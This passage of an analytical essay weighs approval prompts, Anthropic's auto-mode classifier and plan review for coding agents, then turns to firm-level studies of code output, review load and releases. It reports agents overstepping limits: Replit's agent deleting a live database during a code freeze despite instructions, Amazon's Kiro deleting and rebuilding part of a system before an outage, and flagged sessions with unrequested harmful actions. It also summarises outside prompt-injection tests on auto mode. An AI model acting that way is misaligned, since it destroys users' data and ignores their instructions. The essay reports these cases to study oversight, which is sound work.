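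Watching takes more time as runs get longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Watching a turn that long from start to finish adds three-quarters of an hour to W, which would cancel most of the one-hour saving in the net-hours example.

An interruption can also waste the work already done. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent corrected partway through didn't get back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. That developer saves time by stopping a bad run early, but near the end saves little more than the time it would take to review the result.

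### What 1,053 testers caught

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of human approval with auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. During each session, the study replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

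The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053), while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (937). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so a tester who checked everything it allowed would have caught about 5% of its misses. If human and machine errors were unrelated, you would expect the testers to have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

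The break-even rule turns these catch rates into time. As in the earlier example of approval prompts, suppose one action in 1,000 has a serious fault that takes an hour to fix if somebody catches it. A check on one action is then worth:

| Check | Faults caught | Value if an escaped fault costs 10 hours | Value if it costs 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, on average | 13.6% | 4 seconds | 97 seconds |
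| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | 2 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Classifier | 89% | 29 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Person, in addition to the classifier | 0.6% | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |

A prompt that takes ten seconds to read loses time overall if an escaped fault wastes 10 hours. If the fault wastes 200 hours and there is no classifier, the prompt saves more time than it takes, even when the person reading it is inattentive. With a classifier, the extra prompt loses time in both cases. The last row is based on only six commands, but even allowing for chance, the value at 200 hours is unlikely to be more than about nine seconds.

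These are averages over routine prompts. A change to a live database is more likely to cause a serious loss, and a prompt that appears only before such changes is rare enough that the developer may still read it.

The testers' 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fading attention, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

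A smaller experiment found much better human performance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people approved or refused each action in a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went too far. They approved 40.3% of those seven and refused the rest. They had reason to stay alert because more than a third of the actions went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt each. Real work is closer to Anthropic's setup in that respect, since most of an agent's actions are harmless.

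In the same experiment, other participants wrote four rules in advance that determined which actions needed approval. Writing rules takes less time than answering prompts all day, but in the initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, with a confidence interval of 10 to 40 points.

### Approval rates and harm in real sessions

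In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The March article gave the figure as 93%. Careful review could produce a rate that high, since if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only dangerous actions would approve 99.9%. The approval rate alone is therefore not evidence that many people click without reading, although Anthropic thinks it suggests this. The catch rates are better evidence because the study measured them on commands known to be dangerous.

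Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share in auto mode was 2.4%.

Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of harm across all sessions. If monitoring flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto sessions, serious harm would occur in about 0.6 and 0.7 sessions per 1,000, respectively, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. People may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model rather than a person graded the harm.

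Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. In one, testers tried 720 times to steer an agent in auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in what it read, and never succeeded. But even in bypass mode, only 0.09% of such attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded on average. At that rate you would expect fewer than one success in 720 attempts, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the classifier stops them.

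Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Such a limit works even when a person or a classifier makes the wrong decision.

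### Do auto-mode users produce more?

Anthropic's announcement also says that auto-mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). It doesn't specify the comparison group, the period measured, or whether Anthropic adjusted for differences between users.

Auto mode was optional when Anthropic made this claim, so its users had chosen it. People who already used agents heavily saw the most approval prompts, so they had the most reason to switch. They would probably have produced more pull requests than other users in either mode. Users may also have turned auto mode on for simple, repetitive tasks that yield many small changes.

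Some gain is plausible, but prompts would have to take up 96 minutes of an eight-hour day to account for all of a 25% increase in output, because producing 25% more in the same hours means spending 20% less time on each pull request. Answering 100 prompts at ten seconds each takes only 17 minutes. If each prompt also breaks the developer's concentration and takes a full minute, 100 of them take 100 minutes, enough to explain the whole gain. Letting the agent run through lunch or overnight could also contribute.

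As in the Copilot trials, a count of pull requests leaves out the hours colleagues spend reviewing the additional changes. It also doesn't measure how many of those changes needed repairs or would have been worth making by hand.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since agents that run for longer use more of the service it sells. The figure may still be right, but Anthropic hasn't published the method behind it, so it deserves less weight than the tester study, whose counts anyone can check for consistency.

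Anthropic may already have the data for a better test. It made auto mode the default for Team customers on August 14, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves. A difference-in-differences comparison could show whether pull requests rose more among Team customers in the following weeks, and it would be better if it also included review hours and reverts.

### Approving a plan

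Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. A plan covers many actions and describes them in terms of the task, so developers can more easily tell whether the agent has understood what they want.

In Claude Code, the developer rejects a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, so many rejections may be minor adjustments to safe plans. People who ask for a plan may also be working on harder tasks than people who don't. The 39% therefore shows that users engage with plans, but it isn't a catch rate comparable to the 13.6%.

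Plan approval can still save time by preventing wasted runs. In the net-hours example, reviewing and correcting the agent's work takes 54 minutes. If reading a plan takes five minutes, approval saves at least as much time as it takes when about one plan in eleven would otherwise have led to a wasted review. With 39% of plans rejected, about a quarter of the rejections would have to prevent such a review. This leaves out the time spent revising plans, which can be considerable. Some developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues went through several rounds of revision, and one sometimes ended up writing the core of the code by hand to show the agent what was wanted.

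The problems that plans can prevent are also the most common. Asked why they stepped in during a run, 65% of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* cited the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, and 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

But an agent can depart from its plan, or carry out a step of a sensible plan destructively. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the work. Approving a plan is therefore a poor substitute for checking dangerous actions, and the result still needs to be checked.

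### Where developers want to be asked

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 engineers about how often an agent should check in. Twenty of them had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven of the 21 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two others wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a 48-person study by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

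In the larger survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted the agent to ask before it touched security-sensitive, critical or live code, and 57% wanted it to stop when its instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode suits the second preference less well than the first because it encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. Developers who use it may need to resolve ambiguities beforehand, which moves time from W to S.

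Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Whether the practitioners gave an agent permission depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The same command can be acceptable on a test machine and unacceptable on a live one, so a fixed list of commands that need approval will require it too often in some places and too rarely in others.

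In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Knowing about the risks evidently didn't make people read prompts more carefully, so warnings alone probably won't fix inattention.

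Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues' coding agent, is designed to learn when to ask for approval. It records which actions a developer approves, refuses or corrects, and asks less often about the kinds the developer usually approves. In a small test with an invented cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that an AI judge thought such a person would want to see, plus two others. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask, asked about two of the four. The test had one run per setup and no real users.

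Learning from approvals has a serious weakness if people approve without reading. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Hedwig takes an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins, but Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts on average. A system with that threshold could therefore reduce its checks for people who had stopped paying attention. Corrections and rejected plans are probably better signals, because people have to think about the work to correct it or reject a plan.

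### Database deletions and outages

The best-known failures during a run involve large losses. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, when nobody should have changed anything. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the case among irreversible errors, though Lemkin later restored the data.

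Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but this instruction was not a checkpoint because nothing enforced it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. This takes time to set up but then protects every run without requiring approvals.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes and it deleted and rebuilt part of the system. Amazon blamed user error, saying that access controls had given an engineer broader permissions than intended, and said it had since begun requiring peer review for access to live systems. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon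 replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code.

If a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, only the risk added by using an agent counts toward the agent's F, the expected hours of repair. The new approvals also take senior engineers' time on every change they cover. Neither the newspaper's reports nor Amazon's replies give the number of hours spent on approvals or outages prevented by them, so they don't show that the approvals are worth the time.

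These cases show that a single run can cause a loss that far outweighs the hours an agent saves on a typical task. They don't show how often that happens, because reporters cover outages at well-known companies and no one counts the runs in which nothing went wrong.

A larger collection of incidents has the same limitation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports (28% of the total), users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, approval prompts gave them too little information to make an informed decision. Some reports had both problems. These figures don't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than approval prompts. To show that, you would need to know how much agent use ran with automatic approval and how likely people in each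 group were to report a problem.

A team's own clean record is only slightly more informative. If 1,000 runs pass without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. If a disaster takes 2,000 hours to repair, the expected loss could be anywhere from nearly zero to six hours per run. The team would need about 60,000 runs without a disaster to be reasonably sure the expected loss was below six minutes per run.

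## Output of whole firms

A company gains little from faster coding if the extra code waits for review, goes back for repair or never reaches a user. Pass-through is the percentage increase in finished software divided by the percentage increase in code written. If a firm writes 40% more code and finishes 10% more features, its pass-through is 25%. Economists measure it by following whole firms, or large numbers of developers, before and after they adopt agents.

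### Comparing early and late adopters

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) use records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records include code changes, calendars, AI use and issues, which are tasks such as bugs to fix or features to add that teams list in a program called Jira. An issue counts as resolved once the code is live. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

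Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting agents at different times. Suppose firm A adopts in March, firm B adopts in September and firm C never does. From March to August, B and C show what might have happened at A without agents. From September, C does the same for B. The estimate averages many such comparisons.

The key assumption is that without agents, early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that the adoption date depends partly on security checks, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. The assumption fails if firms buy agents because they expect a busy year. It also fails if they introduce something else at the same time, such as a new approval policy, because the estimate then includes both effects.

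The design measures the effect of a firm adopting agents, whether or not each developer uses them. If 60% of a firm's developers use agents and write 50% more code, the firm's code output rises by only 30%.

### More code, little more finished work

An updated version of the paper, dated November 14, extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes its results. The August review figures below come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper.

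| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes also rose, from 13% to about 25%. For every 100 pull requests before adoption, there were 123 afterward, and reviewers sent back about 31 of them instead of 13. The number that passed review without a request for changes rose only 6%, from 87 to about 92. Most of the additional pull requests therefore led to at least one more round of work.

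The August figures imply a pass-through of at most about 40% (12% divided by 30%). The November estimate for resolved issues is slightly above that ceiling. Both results can be right, because the newer data include five more months in which agents improved and spread. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

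The November estimate is also imprecise. If "borderline" means that its confidence interval just touches zero, the interval extends to about 27%, and pass-through could be anywhere from zero to about 60%. Finished work has probably begun to rise, but the size of the increase is not yet known.

The number of resolved issues would understate the gain if teams had started to include more work in each issue. To test this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

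A firm could also benefit by doing the same work with fewer people. The August version found no significant effect on employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and allows a fall of up to 13.8%. If output had risen by the full 12% and engineering staff had fallen by 13.8%, output per engineer would be 30% higher. Both extremes at once are unlikely, but the data are consistent with a moderate gain that would not be detectable in output or staffing alone.

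### A model of speed and quality

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes how quickly developers write drafts and how good those drafts are. Faster writing gives reviewers more to read, and poorer drafts take longer to review. Either effect can make review the step that limits output.

In a simplified model, the amount of finished work is the number of drafts written or the number reviewers have time to deal with, whichever is smaller.

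| Drafts per week | Minutes of review per draft | Review hours available | Finished changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 123 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 123 | 40 | 50 | 75 |
| 123 | 40 | 70 | 105 |
| 123 | 30 | 70 | 123 |

In the third row, the agents reduce output because reviewers spend their fixed hours on poorer drafts. The firm recovers by moving 20 hours from writing to review. After that, writing drafts even faster would not raise output, but better drafts would raise it by 17%.

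Firms seem to move people toward review. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. If these are hours worked, an engineer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing would code for 4.5 fewer hours and review for 2.2 more, a net saving of more than two hours. An engineer who used to spend less than 1.9 hours coding for each hour of review would lose time overall.

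In the simplified model, more reviewer time raises output whether or not drafts are poor, though poor drafts require more of it. The firm needs 82 hours to review 123 drafts at 40 minutes each, and about 62 hours at 30 minutes each. This doesn't support Pipeline Mag's conclusion that adding reviewers may address the wrong problem if the real cause is poor drafts. A better objection is that suitable reviewers are hard to find. Woodruff reports that in 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code.

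Chen and Stratton also use a model to project output over the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, projected output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, projected output rises by 341%. The second figure assumes that reviewers do the same job faster, so it does not estimate what a firm would gain by ending review.

### Is review the obstacle?

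Longer reviews and flat output are what you would expect if review were holding firms back. But several other explanations fit part of the data, and they have different implications for a firm considering less review.

More pull requests lengthen the review queue, as in the earlier model of waiting times, but they don't explain why reviewers ask for changes twice as often. If volume were the whole explanation, each change would be as sound as before, and lighter review would get more work finished with little harm.

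Poorer drafts would explain the requests for changes. The average pull request didn't grow significantly, so reviewers weren't simply getting larger ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* also supports this explanation, reporting that merged agent changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix that human ones had. If drafts are poorer, a firm that checks less would merge more changes but also more faults. Its count of resolved issues would rise immediately, and its hours of repair, F, would rise later.

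Approval rules may have become stricter at the same time. A junior engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and looked at the junior's work about once a week. After outages caused by AI-generated commits, the company also began to require senior approval for AI-generated code. Rules like these would increase delays, and probably requests for changes, even if the average draft were as good as before. Relaxing them or letting a second person approve changes could then raise output. But this is one account from 21 interviews. Comparing pull requests just before and after such a rule took effect would show how much of the increase it caused.

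Woodruff reports that pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer and that active review then took 59% longer. With 36% more pull requests, total review work would have more than doubled if reviewers had spent all the active time reading. But review labor rose by only an estimated 43%, or about 6% per pull request. Much of the "active" time was therefore probably spent waiting between rounds of comments, while the pull request's author or the reviewer did something else.

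Some of the rise in comments may come from AI review tools rather than closer human reading. Pipeline Mag reports that by March 2026, nearly 80% of the firms had used such tools, which wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the August count includes those comments and the earlier count had none, human comments per pull request rose by about 4% rather than 35%. Some firms may have had these tools before they adopted agents, in which case the human increase was larger than 4%.

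Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are stopping the extra faults in agents' code, but the result would be the same if the code had no extra faults and the longer reviews accomplished little. Checking less would save time if that were so, but would do harm if Woodruff is right. The data don't cover outages, and bug reports are a poor guide to them.

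Developers may have resolved the same number of issues but with better tests, clearer documentation or fewer shortcuts, which a count of issues does not measure. If so, pass-through is higher than it appears, and reducing review would not release any hidden output.

The obstacle may also lie outside review. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology divides software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI speeds up the building, but the other two stages are hard to automate. However quickly a team approves code, it can't resolve more issues than someone has decided are worth doing.

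Arithmetic supports this explanation. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* puts writing and testing at 25% to 35% of the work of software development. Suppose the share is 30% and agents make that part 1.44 times as fast. A job of 100 hours then takes 70 + 21 = 91 hours, so the same staff finish about 10% more. That is close to the 14% rise in the November version, even though the calculation assumes that review gets no worse. The rise in lines is only a rough guide to speed, but the calculation shows that low pass-through alone doesn't prove that review has become a bottleneck. The evidence for a bottleneck is the longer delays and the additional requests for changes.

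### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds the same fading of gains among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It combines their public activity from 2022 to 2026 with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work on a task alone.

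Many developers without a recorded AI subscription use AI anyway, so they make a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues instead match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier, and compare how the two developers' activity changes afterward.

Anything else that changed during the year can affect the result. Developers may also adopt an agent just as they start an ambitious project, which would have raised their activity anyway. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and found that adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption. They also compared their autocomplete result with the earlier field experiments on Copilot. These checks make a large bias less likely but can't exclude one for the newest agents, for which no comparable experiment exists.

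The estimates for developers who adopted all three generations are:

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Pipeline Mag gives newer figures of 240%, 80% and 30%, based on data from more than 500,000 developers. If those are right, the gain in commits has grown while the gain in releases has not.

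Most of the decline in this table comes before anyone reviews the code. Lines of code reached 17.3 times their level without AI, while pull requests reached only 2.5 times theirs, and a shortage of reviewers can't explain that gap. Agents may write longer code for the same job, or developers may discard much of it. Review can explain only some of the later decline, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each one without changing the number of releases.

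Autonomous agents appear to have added little to releases. Autocomplete and interactive agents together raised commits by about 140%, and autonomous agents brought the total increase to 180%, which is 17% more commits than without them. Releases rose by 30% in total, and Demirer and colleagues attribute roughly all of that to autocomplete (10%) and interactive agents (20%). The figures are rounded, and projects started with the newest tools may not have reached a release yet.

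Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, they combine in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and a higher value means easier replacement. The estimate is 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, the output of a stage is

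Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives from the previous stage and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If X becomes infinite, Y rises by only 26%. If both double, Y doubles.

The 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the decline in the table, so it is not independent evidence of what caused the decline. The estimate would be similar if the agents had written code that nobody needed. Review is also only part of the model's "human effort", which includes everything people do after the code exists, such as planning a release.

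### New apps without new users

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether more software reached users through the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown sharply since mid-2025 in the Apple and Chrome stores and more slowly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen on any of the four. A larger share of new apps does not reach even a modest audience.

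The additional apps may be poor, or users may take a long time to discover good ones. People's time is also limited, so a better app may mostly take users from other apps, which can benefit people without raising total use. Demirer and colleagues find little support for this last explanation, since more of the new apps have almost no users.

Software that companies build for themselves also doesn't appear in app stores. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organization had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with agentic coding tools. That saves the company money, but it may also add to its maintenance work for years, which a survey about the purchase wouldn't show.

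### Delivery speed and stability

DORA, a research program at Google, popularized metrics for how well teams deliver software, including how often a team releases code, how long a change takes to reach users, and what share of releases cause a failure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* reports no measurable improvement in these metrics at the organizational level, despite gains by individuals.

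DORA's own annual surveys are somewhat more favorable on speed. In 2024, greater use of AI was associated with slower and less stable delivery. In 2025, it was associated with faster but still less stable delivery. These are correlations in what people report about their own teams, so they don't prove that AI caused either change. But they suggest a problem that a count of resolved issues would miss, since a team can deliver more and also spend more time on failures.

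Newer data from CircleCI, which sells software that builds and tests code automatically, point to improving stability. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), in the company's newsletter, draws on 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken versions sooner. Yet most teams were not delivering faster, and activity on unfinished branches had grown 40% since the first quarter.

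Unfinished branches take up people's time for the same reasons as pull requests that wait for review. If a team finishes changes at the same rate as before but has 40% more open at once, Little's law in queueing theory implies that the average change takes 40% longer from start to finish. CircleCI's figure counts activity rather than open branches, so it indicates the delay only roughly.

### What firm data and task trials each miss

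Firm data include the work that an agent creates for other people. If a developer finishes a task an hour early but a colleague spends an hour reviewing the change, a task trial still records an hour saved, while firm data show the colleague resolving fewer issues that week. Firm totals also reflect repairs, abandoned projects and delays between teams, if these happen before the study ends.

But none of these firm-level studies measures how long a given task takes. If developers use the time they save to learn, help customers or go home earlier, output stays flat even though tasks take less time. Firms and developers also choose when to adopt agents. A trial can assign agents at random, so it can show their effect more clearly, though it answers a narrower question.

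Agents can also save substantial time on each task without detectably raising a firm's output. Suppose a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and a trial correctly finds that agents cut this by 20%. The saving is 2.4 hours, or 6% of the week. Even if all of it went into new features, the gain would have been too small to distinguish from zero in the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper.

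Neither kind of study has yet isolated the effect of checking less. The method Chen and Stratton used for agents could do so if enough firms relaxed their approval rules at different times. Researchers would compare finished work before and after each rule change. They would also need records of outages and repair hours, because Jira issues can show that a firm merged more code, but not the problems the extra merges caused.
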